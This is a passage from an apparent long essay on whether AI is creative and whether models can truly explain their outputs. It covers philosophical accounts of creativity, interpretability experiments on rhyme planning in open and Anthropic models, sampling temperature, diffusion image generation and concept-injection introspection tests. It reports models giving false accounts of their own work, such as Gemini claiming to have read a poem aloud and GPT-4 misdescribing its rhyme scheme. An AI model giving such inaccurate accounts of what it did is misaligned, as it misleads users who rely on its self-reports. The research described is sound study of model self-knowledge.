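Gaut thinks creative people work with "flair", which includes purpose but also understanding the domain, judging when its rules apply, and evaluating the process along the way to know when to continue, change course or stop. This kind of evaluation is close to monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, but a painter can do much of it by looking at the canvas. Brainard argued that GPT-4 couldn't criticise its own work in this way because it had nowhere to write down intermediate steps. Newer models can write them down, though *R2-Write* found that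 open models rarely did so to check their writing.

Amy Kind, whom Langland-Hassan quotes, comes closest to requiring self-explanation. People find out that others have used their imagination partly by talking to them about how they worked. Kind therefore suggests that we may have to wait until machines can explain how they reached their output before judging them. This seems to make explanation a way to detect creativity rather than part of it. The blog post *Creative products and creative processes* lists metacognitive awareness alongside consciousness, agency and autonomy as conditions that might exclude AI, but expresses doubt that any of them is essential to human creativity.

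| Reason for excluding a maker | What the maker would need | Does this need self-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| The work was an accident | An aim that guided the work | No |
| The maker has no beliefs or desires | Beliefs and desires | No |
| The maker isn't responsible for the work | Values that the work expresses, or an appreciation of the work | Not clearly |
| The maker isn't curious | A motive to find something out | No |
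| The maker doesn't evaluate the work in progress | Monitoring and control | Some |
| The maker has no conscious goal | Awareness of the goal | Yes, but only of the goal |
| The maker can't explain the work | An accurate account of the process | Yes |

Gemini's false claim to have read its elephant poem aloud therefore matters little to most of these arguments, whereas a lack of goals would matter much more.

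### Creativity as tuning

Langland-Hassan thinks there is strong initial evidence that generative AI is creative in the way an ordinary creative adult is. Some of it comes from the Torrance tests, a widely used measure of creativity with tasks such as listing alternative uses for an object. In a study by Erik Guzik and colleagues, GPT-4 took the verbal tests eight times, and 24 students took them once. GPT-4's best session matched or beat the best student on fluency, flexibility and originality. But the tests score only the answers, so they can't settle a dispute about the process that produced them.

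Langland-Hassan's main argument against requiring intention draws on how songwriters describe their work. Paul Simon says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young says he stops writing as soon as he starts to think, and starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere. Langland-Hassan argues that if creativity required intention, songs that arise this way wouldn't count as creative.

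These works are not flukes either. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning. Langland-Hassan thinks that experience and genes have "tuned" Young in a similar way, and that training tunes a neural network across millions of parameters. In each case, the tuning explains why good work comes out even if nobody intended that particular work. He leaves open whether AI systems are agents, because on his account they don't need to be.

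The songwriters show that people can be creative without consciously planning each line, but not that creativity needs no aim at all. Young sits down to write, stops when he notices he has started to think, and later decides to go on. He may not intend any particular line, but he intends to write a song, and knowing when to stop is part of what Gaut means by flair. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) adds that some philosophers accept unconscious intentions, so a line can come from the subconscious and still be intentional.

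Langland-Hassan answers the argument from praise by explaining why praise and agency so often go together. People like to praise artists, and praising a fluke makes no sense. Neither fact makes agency necessary, since work can be unintended without being a fluke. Kauppinen, in *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit*, also thinks that standard theories of responsibility fit art badly. Those theories began with moral praise and blame for voluntary actions, but a poet can deserve credit for a poem that came without effort or control. Kauppinen cites Frances, a character in a Sally Rooney novel, who takes a compliment as praise for the way she thinks and feels.

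This reply doesn't help models much, because they would still need a way of thinking and feeling that could be praised. Langland-Hassan concedes something similar when he suspects that general-purpose AI lacks an individual perspective, because developers train it on nearly everything they can collect from the internet. Brainard makes much the same complaint about the cheese sonnet, although she and Langland-Hassan disagree about whether AI can be creative.

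### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues think tuning isn't enough for creativity. A tuned system might produce one good painting and then break down, or keep producing the same painting. They propose that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not merely at random. Having this ability doesn't require using it again, so Emily Brontë was creative even though *Wuthering Heights* is her only novel.

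Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so people infer it from several kinds of evidence:

- the system has produced good work repeatedly;
- its work is unpredictable but not random;
- it stated an intention beforehand, or can explain afterwards how and why it made the work;
- someone designed it to produce such work;
- it adapts to obstacles, as a chatbot does when it rewrites a story after a user calls the first version uncreative.

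Pearson and colleagues would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it couldn't communicate anything about its intentions. They think human artists seem more creative than machines partly because people can see in much more detail how they work. On their account, calling a machine creative expresses approval of what it can do, but doesn't imply that it deserves praise.

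This account gives intention an important role without requiring it, which is probably its main attraction. But it doesn't distinguish explanations that draw on the process that produced the work from those that don't. A language model can explain a poem from the wording alone, so its explanations are much weaker evidence of creative ability than a poet's, unless there are other reasons to think they depend on how it wrote the poem.

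Other philosophers keep an agency condition but make it easier to meet. Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, argues that a minimal kind of goal-directed agency satisfies the reasons for requiring agency, and that those reasons don't support requiring intentional action, which people usually take to involve mental states. Tom McClelland (2026) points out, in a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, that defenders of artificial creativity can easily deny that agency requires consciousness, but their opponents can just as easily insist that it does, which leaves a "dialectical stalemate". Pearson and colleagues hope to avoid the stalemate by treating intention only as evidence.

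### Counting "creative AI"

Defenders of the intentional agency condition often appeal to what people would or wouldn't call creative, so Pearson and colleagues looked at what people write. They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in two collections of English text, Google Books (1900 to 2022) and News on the Web (online newspaper and magazine articles, 2010 to 2022). Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in Google Books from about 2017, and it also rose in News on the Web.

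Pearson and colleagues admit that the phrase also appears when writers deny that AI can be creative or report on the debate neutrally, and they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. "Creative AI" can also mean AI used in creative work. Brainard notes that people call a painter's brush and palette creative tools in this sense, without meaning that the brush is creative.

People also wrote much more about AI during these years, so "creative AI" could have become more common even if writers were no more inclined to think of AI as creative. It would be more informative to count how often writers who mention AI call it creative, and to read a sample of the passages to see what they mean. Both searches end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss nearly all the writing about the chatbots now in dispute.

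In a survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which Pearson and colleagues cite, people judged artificial agents to have much less agency and creativity than humans, and the two judgements tended to go together. This could be because people think creativity requires agency, or because they merely treat agency as a sign of creativity.

### An accident, evolution and a mistaken poet

The spilled paint example doesn't favour the intentional agency condition over its main rivals, because they all imply that the person who knocked the paint over wasn't creative. Nothing had tuned the person to produce that painting, and they couldn't do it again except by luck. The example counts only against judging creativity by the product alone, as the psychologist Teresa Amabile does. If the person had looked at the canvas, seen that it was good and decided to keep it, whether they were creative would be less clear, because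 choosing can be creative too. Harold Cohen chose among AARON's pictures in this way.

Evolution has produced an enormous number of new and valuable forms, but it has no intentions. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, argue that it is still creative, and reject the traditional link between creativity, agents and praise. Anyone who thinks creativity requires intentional agency has to disagree, or treat "creative" as a figure of speech when it is applied to evolution.

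Pearson and colleagues also count evolution as creative, but it doesn't clearly fit their definition. They require a creative system to work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, yet they describe evolution as blind, unlike programs that have a goal from the start. If being goal-directed requires having a goal, evolution doesn't meet this requirement. If it only means being non-random, evolution does, but so might a cloud that keeps producing new and beautiful snowflakes. They can't exclude the cloud for failing to adapt to obstacles, because they deny that adapting is necessary. They would probably have to require a real goal, which would bring their view close to Helliwell's and exclude evolution.

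The remaining case is a model that reliably produces good work but misdescribes how it does so. GPT-4 came close to this when it wrote Langland-Hassan a twelve-line poem about whether AI is creative. When he asked for its reasons, it listed several decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme for each stanza, but the poem rhymes AABB throughout. Gemini, by contrast, correctly described the rhyme scheme of its elephant poem.

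Suppose a model wrote a thousand good poems and gave an explanation like this for each. Langland-Hassan could still call the model creative, as could Pearson and colleagues, since the quality of the poems would be no accident. Pearson and colleagues would lose one kind of evidence, but the poems would easily make up for it. Kind might withhold judgement, and Gaut might take the mistakes as a sign that the model doesn't understand verse. Most defenders of the intentional agency condition, though, would ask whether the model had goals that guided the poems. The bad explanations wouldn't settle that, since a songwriter can intend her lines to rhyme and still say "ABAB" when she means "AABB".

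### Who gets the credit

People who deny that a model is creative can still credit the humans behind it. This is easiest with older programs that follow explicit rules. Langland-Hassan argues that whoever wrote the rules must already have had the interesting outputs in mind, so the creativity is theirs. But nobody writes such rules for a neural network, which gets its abilities from training.

Pearson and colleagues argue that programmers can't have intended a model's outputs because they don't foresee them. Lack of foresight can't be the whole reason, since Gaut's principle is that creative people never know precisely what they will make and how. Holyoak didn't foresee the hopeful ending of his own poem, but it is still his. He was working on that poem, whereas the engineers behind ChatGPT had no aims for a sonnet about cheese.

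The person who writes the prompt does have such aims, but they may be very slight. Brainard asked for a sonnet about cheese because she thought it would be funny. Some image generators rewrite the user's prompt before using it, which further reduces the user's contribution. Pearson and colleagues concede that this may differ when one person both builds or curates a small model and prompts it. Allison Parrish, a poet who writes programs that produce poetry, takes full credit for her books. She compares the program to Pollock's paint can, which nobody lists as a co-author of his paintings.

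Others attribute the creativity to the whole arrangement of people and software. Pearson and colleagues object that this clashes with a growing intuition that the creativity comes mainly from the AI system. But they criticise defenders of the intentional agency condition for relying on intuitions, so the objection is hardly decisive. Roberts and Krueger, in *Musical agency and collaboration in the digital age*, explore the possibility that it is fictionally true that an AI system is creative, even when it isn't literally true. Musicians could then treat the system as a member of the ensemble without believing that it is one.

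Brainard considers everyone who might deserve credit for the cheese sonnet, including ChatGPT's engineers, the people who rated its answers during training, the people who wrote its training texts, and herself. She concludes that none of them seems responsible for it, and that ChatGPT isn't either. It sounds strange to say that no one is responsible for a sonnet, though people readily accept this about Gaut's tree.

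It seems more sensible to assign credit for particular choices than for the whole poem. Brainard chose the subject and the form, and deserves any credit for them. Neither she nor the engineers chose to rhyme "mac and cheese" with "a feast to appease". If ChatGPT has no aims of its own, nobody deserves credit for that rhyme, even though something caused it.

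## What settles a word or an image: plans, chance and noise

A true explanation of why ChatGPT rhymed "mac and cheese" with "a feast to appease" would have to describe what caused the rhyme. Some words result partly from a plan that the model formed before it began the line. When a word also or instead depends on a random draw, no account of the model's reasons can fully explain it.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

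A model could rhyme a line by improvising, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, choosing the rhyme word first and writing towards it. The explanation "I wanted to end on 'rabbit', so I compared his hunger to one" would be true only if the model had planned.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for plans inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool that breaks activations down into features, patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which is the best sign of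 a plan, because a model that was improvising would not have chosen those words to lead up to "rabbit".

The researchers could also make the model end its line with "green", even though it didn't rhyme. This worked only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. So even for this one model, the claim "I had the rhyme in mind from the start" could be true of only some poems.

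*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a similar example from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model already represented "fight" at the start of the second line, and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the network, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

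Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which researchers removed the most active representations of this kind throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry was worse than a much smaller model's. Its summaries and multi-step reasoning also got much worse, so the damage wasn't specific to planning rhymes.

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) find the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku persuasive but point out that it consists of only a few examples. Several groups have therefore looked for the same thing in open models.

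### Finding a rhyme and showing that the model uses it

Probing and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same line of verse. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both methods on the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In one of their tests, a model is prompted for a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and it might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

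Researchers recorded a model's activations at the line break in 1,000 couplets and trained a linear probe to predict from them the word the model would use to end the second line. They tested the probe on 200 other couplets. But a probe that correctly predicts "night" may only be detecting traces of "fright" from the first line, which attention copied to the line break but the model doesn't use later.

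To patch the rhyme, they also ran the model on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright". They then copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, leaving "fright" in the visible text. If the model now rhymes with "fear", the activations at the line break control the rhyme. If it still writes "night", the rhyme must come from somewhere else, most likely the word "fright". The same test works at that word, and in one successful case the patched model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear."

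Judging by the probes, all three families seem to plan once the models are large enough. In the largest model of each family, a probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Patching gave a very different result. Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui patched, only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on the line break. Patching the best single layer redirected 63 per cent of Gemma's lines to the other rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). The table shows the results of patching every layer at once, with each figure based on 100 sampled lines. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

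| Model | Lines that took the other rhyme after a patch at the last word | After a patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Most of these models seem to go back to the last word of the first line for the rhyme. Llama-3-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the line break, so size alone can't explain the difference.

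Gemma-3-27B appears to move information about the rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break partway through its layers. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57 per cent of lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the best layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

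The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and at the layer with the strongest effect the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Ma and Rui also accept that a patch might show how the model responds to a rhyme planted at the line break, rather than what it normally uses there. The timing makes it more likely that the model normally gets the rhyme from the line break, because otherwise it is hard to see why changing the last word would stop having an effect at about the same layer.

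### How far ahead models plan

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model. For lines ending in words like "sick" and "pain", the steering vector is

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ain}} - \bar h_{\text{-ick}})$$

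They added this vector at a single position and let the model write the second line. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so Gemma-3-27B may be unusual, but it isn't the only model that shows this effect.

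The steering often changed more than the last word. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with about 1 billion parameters or more.

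*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is more sceptical, partly because it sets a stricter test. It counts something as planning only if the representation of the later word also makes the model write a context that suits that word. When the researchers changed the rhyme information at the end of the first line, the largest Qwen3 model they steered, with 14 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is quite good for a model that normally rhymes only about 60 per cent of the time. But the lines it wrote after this change didn't suit the new rhyme any better than its original lines did. When the researchers removed the last word from each line, the steered model completed both kinds of line with the new rhyme about equally often.

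These results may be compatible, because many models may have the rhyme's sound available all along and start preparing for a particular word only a few words before they reach it. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads were mostly responsible for how Gemma 2 9B uses the rhyme. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected the choice of words only towards the end of the second line. In a minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, features for a particular word became active shortly before that word, as with "night" in "in the night".

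Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much simpler case of planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen3-14B had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected smaller models that had wrongly written "a". The same interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which seems to be what these models write by default.

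If a model says that it wrote "an" because the next word starts with a vowel, it may well be right about the cause. Saying that it wrote "a" because the next word starts with a consonant is equally correct about grammar, but probably wrong about what happened in the network.

### Small models and a corrected replication

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported finding Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning site in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Injecting a feature for "around" at the final position raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while injecting it at any other position had no effect.

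In July 2026 Jacopin added a note of corrections. The final position in these prompts comes immediately before the rhyme word, whereas the line break in the Claude experiment comes before the whole line. Injecting the feature at the line break did not affect the rhyme in either small model. The corrected result is much weaker evidence of planning, since pushing a model towards a word just as it is about to write one doesn't show that it had been planning any word.

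A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), gave small models a fairer chance to plan by letting them write the whole last line. With "around" injected at the line break, Gemma 2 2B started the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The injection strongly affected the next word but had no effect on the rhyme six words later.

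The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also patched Gemma 2 2B without using features. The patch replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the last word of its third line, which set a different rhyme. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they carried some information about how the previous line had ended, but the rhyme didn't depend on it, as in most of Ma and Rui's models.

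Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". The largest of these models has 2.6 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. The patching experiment also covered only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the prompts the experiment needed.

A chatbot's explanation of a rhyme can therefore be true or false depending on quite small differences in wording. "I chose 'night' to rhyme with 'fright'" would be roughly true of most of the larger models here, because changing what they have stored at "fright" changes the rhyme. "I had 'night' in mind before I began the line" would be true of far fewer, and even in Gemma-3-27B the experiments show control over the sound rather than over that particular word. Human poets say both kinds of thing, so a model that imitates them could easily write either. (Whether a planned rhyme amounts to an intention is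 a further question.)

### The random draw

Even when a model has planned a rhyme, chance can still decide which word appears. The software works out each token's probability from a score that the network gives it:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only three words can follow "Gentle giants, grey and", and the network scores "grand" at 2, "great" at 1.5 and "green" at 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the middle column.

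| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grand | 2 | 57% | 72% |
| great | 1.5 | 35% | 27% |
| green | 0 | 8% | 1% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "grand" if the number is below 0.57, "great" if it is between 0.57 and 0.92, and "green" if it is higher.

Suppose the number is 0.7 and "great" appears. The scores explain why "great" was likely, and researchers might be able to trace them back to the elephants, the alliteration or a rhyme. But "grand" had a higher score. "Great" was chosen instead because of the random number, which comes from outside the model and has nothing to do with elephants or poetry.

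If a user asks why the poem says "great" and not "grand", the accurate answer is that both words were likely and the random draw picked "great". A chatbot is much more likely to say that "great" has a softer sound. The word may sound softer, and that may even have raised its score, but it didn't decide between the two. The scores explain much better why the poem says "great" and not "green", since "great" was more than four times as likely.

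As the temperature approaches 0, the software almost always picks the word with the highest score, so the scores explain why it chose "grand" over "great". Chatbot users usually don't know the temperature, and whether a model can work out its own temperature is a separate question.

A plan and a random draw can each determine part of the same choice. In an invented example, a model planning to rhyme with "fright" at the end of the next line might give "night" a probability of 0.5, "light" 0.3, "sight" 0.15 and all non-rhyming words together 0.05. If the draw produced "light", "because it rhymes" would be a very good explanation of why the line ended with a rhyming word, but it wouldn't explain why that word was "light" rather than "night" or "sight".

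Chance also builds up over a line. If a line has eight words, and the most probable word at each step has a probability of 57 per cent, the chance of drawing the most probable word every time is 0.57 to the eighth power, or about 1 per cent. Almost every such line will therefore contain at least one less probable word. Once the software has drawn a word, however, the model has to continue from it, and the word can become a real reason for what follows. If "great" happens to end a line in a rhyming poem, the next line probably needs a rhyme for "great". A fully accurate explanation of that next line would include both the need for a rhyme and the random draw that produced "great".

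Jacopin's experiment with "around" shows how well models can fit an arbitrary word into a poem. Jacopin forced the line to open with "around", and Gemma 2 2B completed it as an ordinary sentence about a beach that still met the rhyme. A reader who saw only the finished couplet would have no reason to suspect that the word had been imposed, and could easily explain why the poet had opened with it.

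Because of the random draws, most of the rhyme experiments report rates instead of single cases. Ma and Rui sampled 20 lines for each pair of prompts, and Jacopin sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A patch that redirects 63 per cent of lines has changed the odds of a rhyme, but a few of those lines might have taken the other rhyme without it, as 4 of Gemma 2 2B's 1,260 unpatched lines did. These rates are strong evidence about what controls the model's rhymes in general, but somewhat weaker evidence about why any one line rhymed as it did.

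### How a picture comes out of noise

Many image generators use a method called diffusion, in which most or all of the chance comes at the start. Developers add different amounts of random noise to a large collection of captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, like the static on an old television. The network estimates which part of it is noise, the software removes some of that, and they repeat this, often a few dozen times. The broad layout usually appears early and the fine detail late. Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end.

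The prompt affects every step. In a common technique called classifier-free guidance, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

If the estimate for one point in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and $w$ is 5, the software uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.1, or 0.7. A higher $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety.

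The finished picture therefore depends on the prompt, the trained network, the settings and the starting noise. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. Changing only the starting noise produces a different picture. Reusing the same noise, prompt and settings normally produces the same picture, so people can check some explanations without examining the network's internals.

Suppose someone asks for an elephant at a waterhole, and the elephant appears on the left. They can keep the prompt and generate a hundred pictures from different noise. If the elephant is on the left in about half of them, the starting noise probably settled its position in the original, and there was no artistic reason for it. If it is on the left in 95 of them, the network tends to put it there, perhaps because of the photographs it learned from. They can also keep the noise and change the prompt.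 If the elephant moves to the right when they take out the waterhole, mentioning the waterhole helped determine its original position.

Even then, the test can't fully support the explanation "I put the elephant on the left to leave room for the water." The elephant's position might depend on the water only because photographs often show the two in that arrangement. To support the claim about leaving room, researchers would have to find something inside the network that represents the free space and show that changing it moves the elephant.

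### Who explains the picture

When a chatbot makes a picture for a user, it often writes a prompt and sends it to a separate image generator. If the user asks why the elephant in the picture is on the left, the chatbot will probably give an answer about balance or composition, even though the generator placed it there. The generator is a different network, and the chatbot's attention can't reach its activations. The two networks exchange only the prompt and, in some systems, the finished picture.

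If the chatbot gets the picture back, it processes it much as it would a photograph the user had uploaded. It then explains the composition as an outside observer would, and another model with access to the same picture and prompt would be equally well placed to explain it. If the chatbot doesn't get the picture back, it is in a worse position than the user, because only the user can see where the elephant is.

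The chatbot is better placed to explain the prompt. Suppose the user asked only for an elephant, and the chatbot added "at dusk, beside an acacia tree". If it says it added the tree to suggest the savanna, it is explaining its own text, and the explanation could draw on the activations that produced that text, if they are still available. It is like someone who commissions a painting and can say what they asked for but not why the painter used so much ochre. Anyone who can see the prompt can check which details the chatbot asked for. If the prompt doesn't specify left or right, for example, the chatbot can't have chosen the side.

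Some models make both the text and the picture, and generate the picture as they do words, one token at a time, with each token standing for a small part of the image. When such a model later explains the picture, it can attend to the activations at the picture's positions, just as it can with a poem. Its explanation of where the elephant stands could then draw on the activations that led to that placement. But the software samples these tokens at random too, so chance may have settled many of the details.

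Other designs lie in between. In some, a language model produces vectors that describe the picture, and a diffusion network turns them into an image. The language model might settle that there is an elephant and roughly where it stands, while the diffusion network and its starting noise settle the wrinkles on its trunk. A single network can also use diffusion for pictures and ordinary prediction for text. If it keeps only the finished picture for the rest of the conversation, it no longer has the activations from the denoising steps when the user asks about the picture, and it has to look at the picture as if for the first time.

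So a company's statement that one model makes both text and pictures doesn't show whether the model can explain its pictures. That depends on which activations remain when the model is asked, and on whether its explanation uses them. Researchers could test this much as Lindsey did with the planted word "bread". They could change the stored activations without changing the visible picture, then ask the model again why the elephant is on the left.

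## Whether models detect their own states or only that something is odd

If researchers altered a model's stored activations and its explanation of a picture changed, the model might only have detected that something was wrong and made up a plausible reason, without reading the activations themselves. Its detection would then be like a dashboard warning light that comes on for any engine fault without showing which part has failed. Such a signal would be nearly useless for explaining a line of verse, because nothing goes wrong inside a model when it writes an ordinary line.

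The same doubt applies to concept injection. Researchers who have repeated Lindsey's test on open models can add controls and trace the mechanism. Most of them find that some models report a thought more often after an injection than without one, but they disagree about how to interpret these reports.

### Whether an injection just makes the model answer "yes"

Injecting a concept into a model might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no sign of this in Claude, but some smaller models show it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, describes a test in which Victor Godet asked Mistral-22B whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Injecting a concept pushed the model towards "yes" about as strongly on this question as on the question about injected thoughts.

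*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B, whose apparent success on yes-or-no questions comes from a general bias towards "yes". But the model could also locate injections with 88 per cent accuracy and compare their strengths with 83 per cent accuracy. A bias towards "yes" can't explain those results, because "yes" doesn't answer either question. Anomaly detection could explain them, since a model might find the strangest part of a prompt without registering what made it strange. *Introspection or entropy?* also compares the introspection question with unrelated factual ones, and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

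The bias seems to depend on how sure the model is of its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 24 factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting a concept changed the probability of "yes" on these questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the change was as large as 25.8 points. The largest change was 39.1 points when the question was about injections, but under some prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions. A model has little basis for knowing whether someone has tampered with it, so uncertainty could also explain part of the change on the injection question.

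Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls closer to the original prompt. They kept the story about a researcher who can inject thoughts, but instead asked Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received an injection, whether Qwen itself now felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

At many layers, an injection made Qwen answer "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which suggests a bias specific to this kind of prompt. At layer 30, Qwen answered "yes" more often about itself, with an average detection rate of 53.9 per cent across injection strengths. But at one of those strengths, it also answered that it felt it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed about the cow 16.3 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that there is a real effect at such layers.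 It is probably much smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

Macar and colleagues have a geometric argument against the simplest form of the bias. Suppose that only one direction $d$ in a model's activations pushes it towards "yes". If $A$ and $B$ are two concept vectors, injecting their difference in one order pushes the model exactly as far towards "yes" as the opposite order pushes it away:

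$$(B - A)\cdot d = -(A - B)\cdot d$$

If a model detected only a push in one direction, at most one of the two opposite injections for a pair of concepts should lead to a detection. The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma-3-27B with 1,000 pairs of concepts that it detected fairly often, and in 23.3 per cent of the pairs it detected both injections. So the model must be responding to more than a push in one direction. But a detector that reacted to any large enough disturbance would also pass this test.

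### How Gemma-3-27B detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma by injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of its 62 layers. At the best strength, the model reported a thought in about 39 per cent of trials, and it never did so without an injection. The process has roughly three steps:

1. The injection activates a very large number of features in the next few layers. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms after an injection of "granite". Others are more general, such as features for interjections. The researchers call them evidence carriers, and each contributes very little.
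2. The evidence carriers weaken a smaller group of features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "No".
3. If the gates become weak enough, the default "No" loses its hold and the model reports a thought.

Resetting the gates to their normal values after an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one led the model to report a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Features that push the model towards "Yes" had no comparable effect.

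This is good evidence that the report depends on an internal state. But very different concepts weaken the same gates, so the gates can't carry much information about which concept weakened them. The model names the concept largely through other features in later layers. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it only had to name the concept, it was right 57.7 per cent of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2 per cent.

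Macar and colleagues call the process anomaly detection. They think it is more substantial than a bias towards "yes", because the model has to assess whether its state fits the rest of the context. They also warn that injection is highly artificial, and that the same mechanism may play no part in a model's other reports about itself.

### Where the ability comes from

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. To find out which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage.

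One stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce good answers. The next, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers also ran short versions of this training. The table shows the detection rate minus the rate of false claims, so a model that answers at random scores zero.

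| Training | Detections minus false claims |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (published version) | −11.5 points |
| Preference optimisation (published version) | +9.8 points |
| Fine-tuning, then a short preference run | +14.4 points |
| Same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |
| Fine-tuning, then more copying of the preferred answers | −13.5 points |

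The topic of the answers hardly mattered, since training on any single topic produced some ability and leaving any one topic out did not remove it. Copying the preferred answers didn't produce the ability at all, which counts against the view that models learn such reports by copying people's accounts of their inner lives. However, preference optimisation also reduced false claims to almost zero, and some of the improvement may come from the model learning to say "no" unless something overrides it. The researchers did not establish why comparing answers has this effect.

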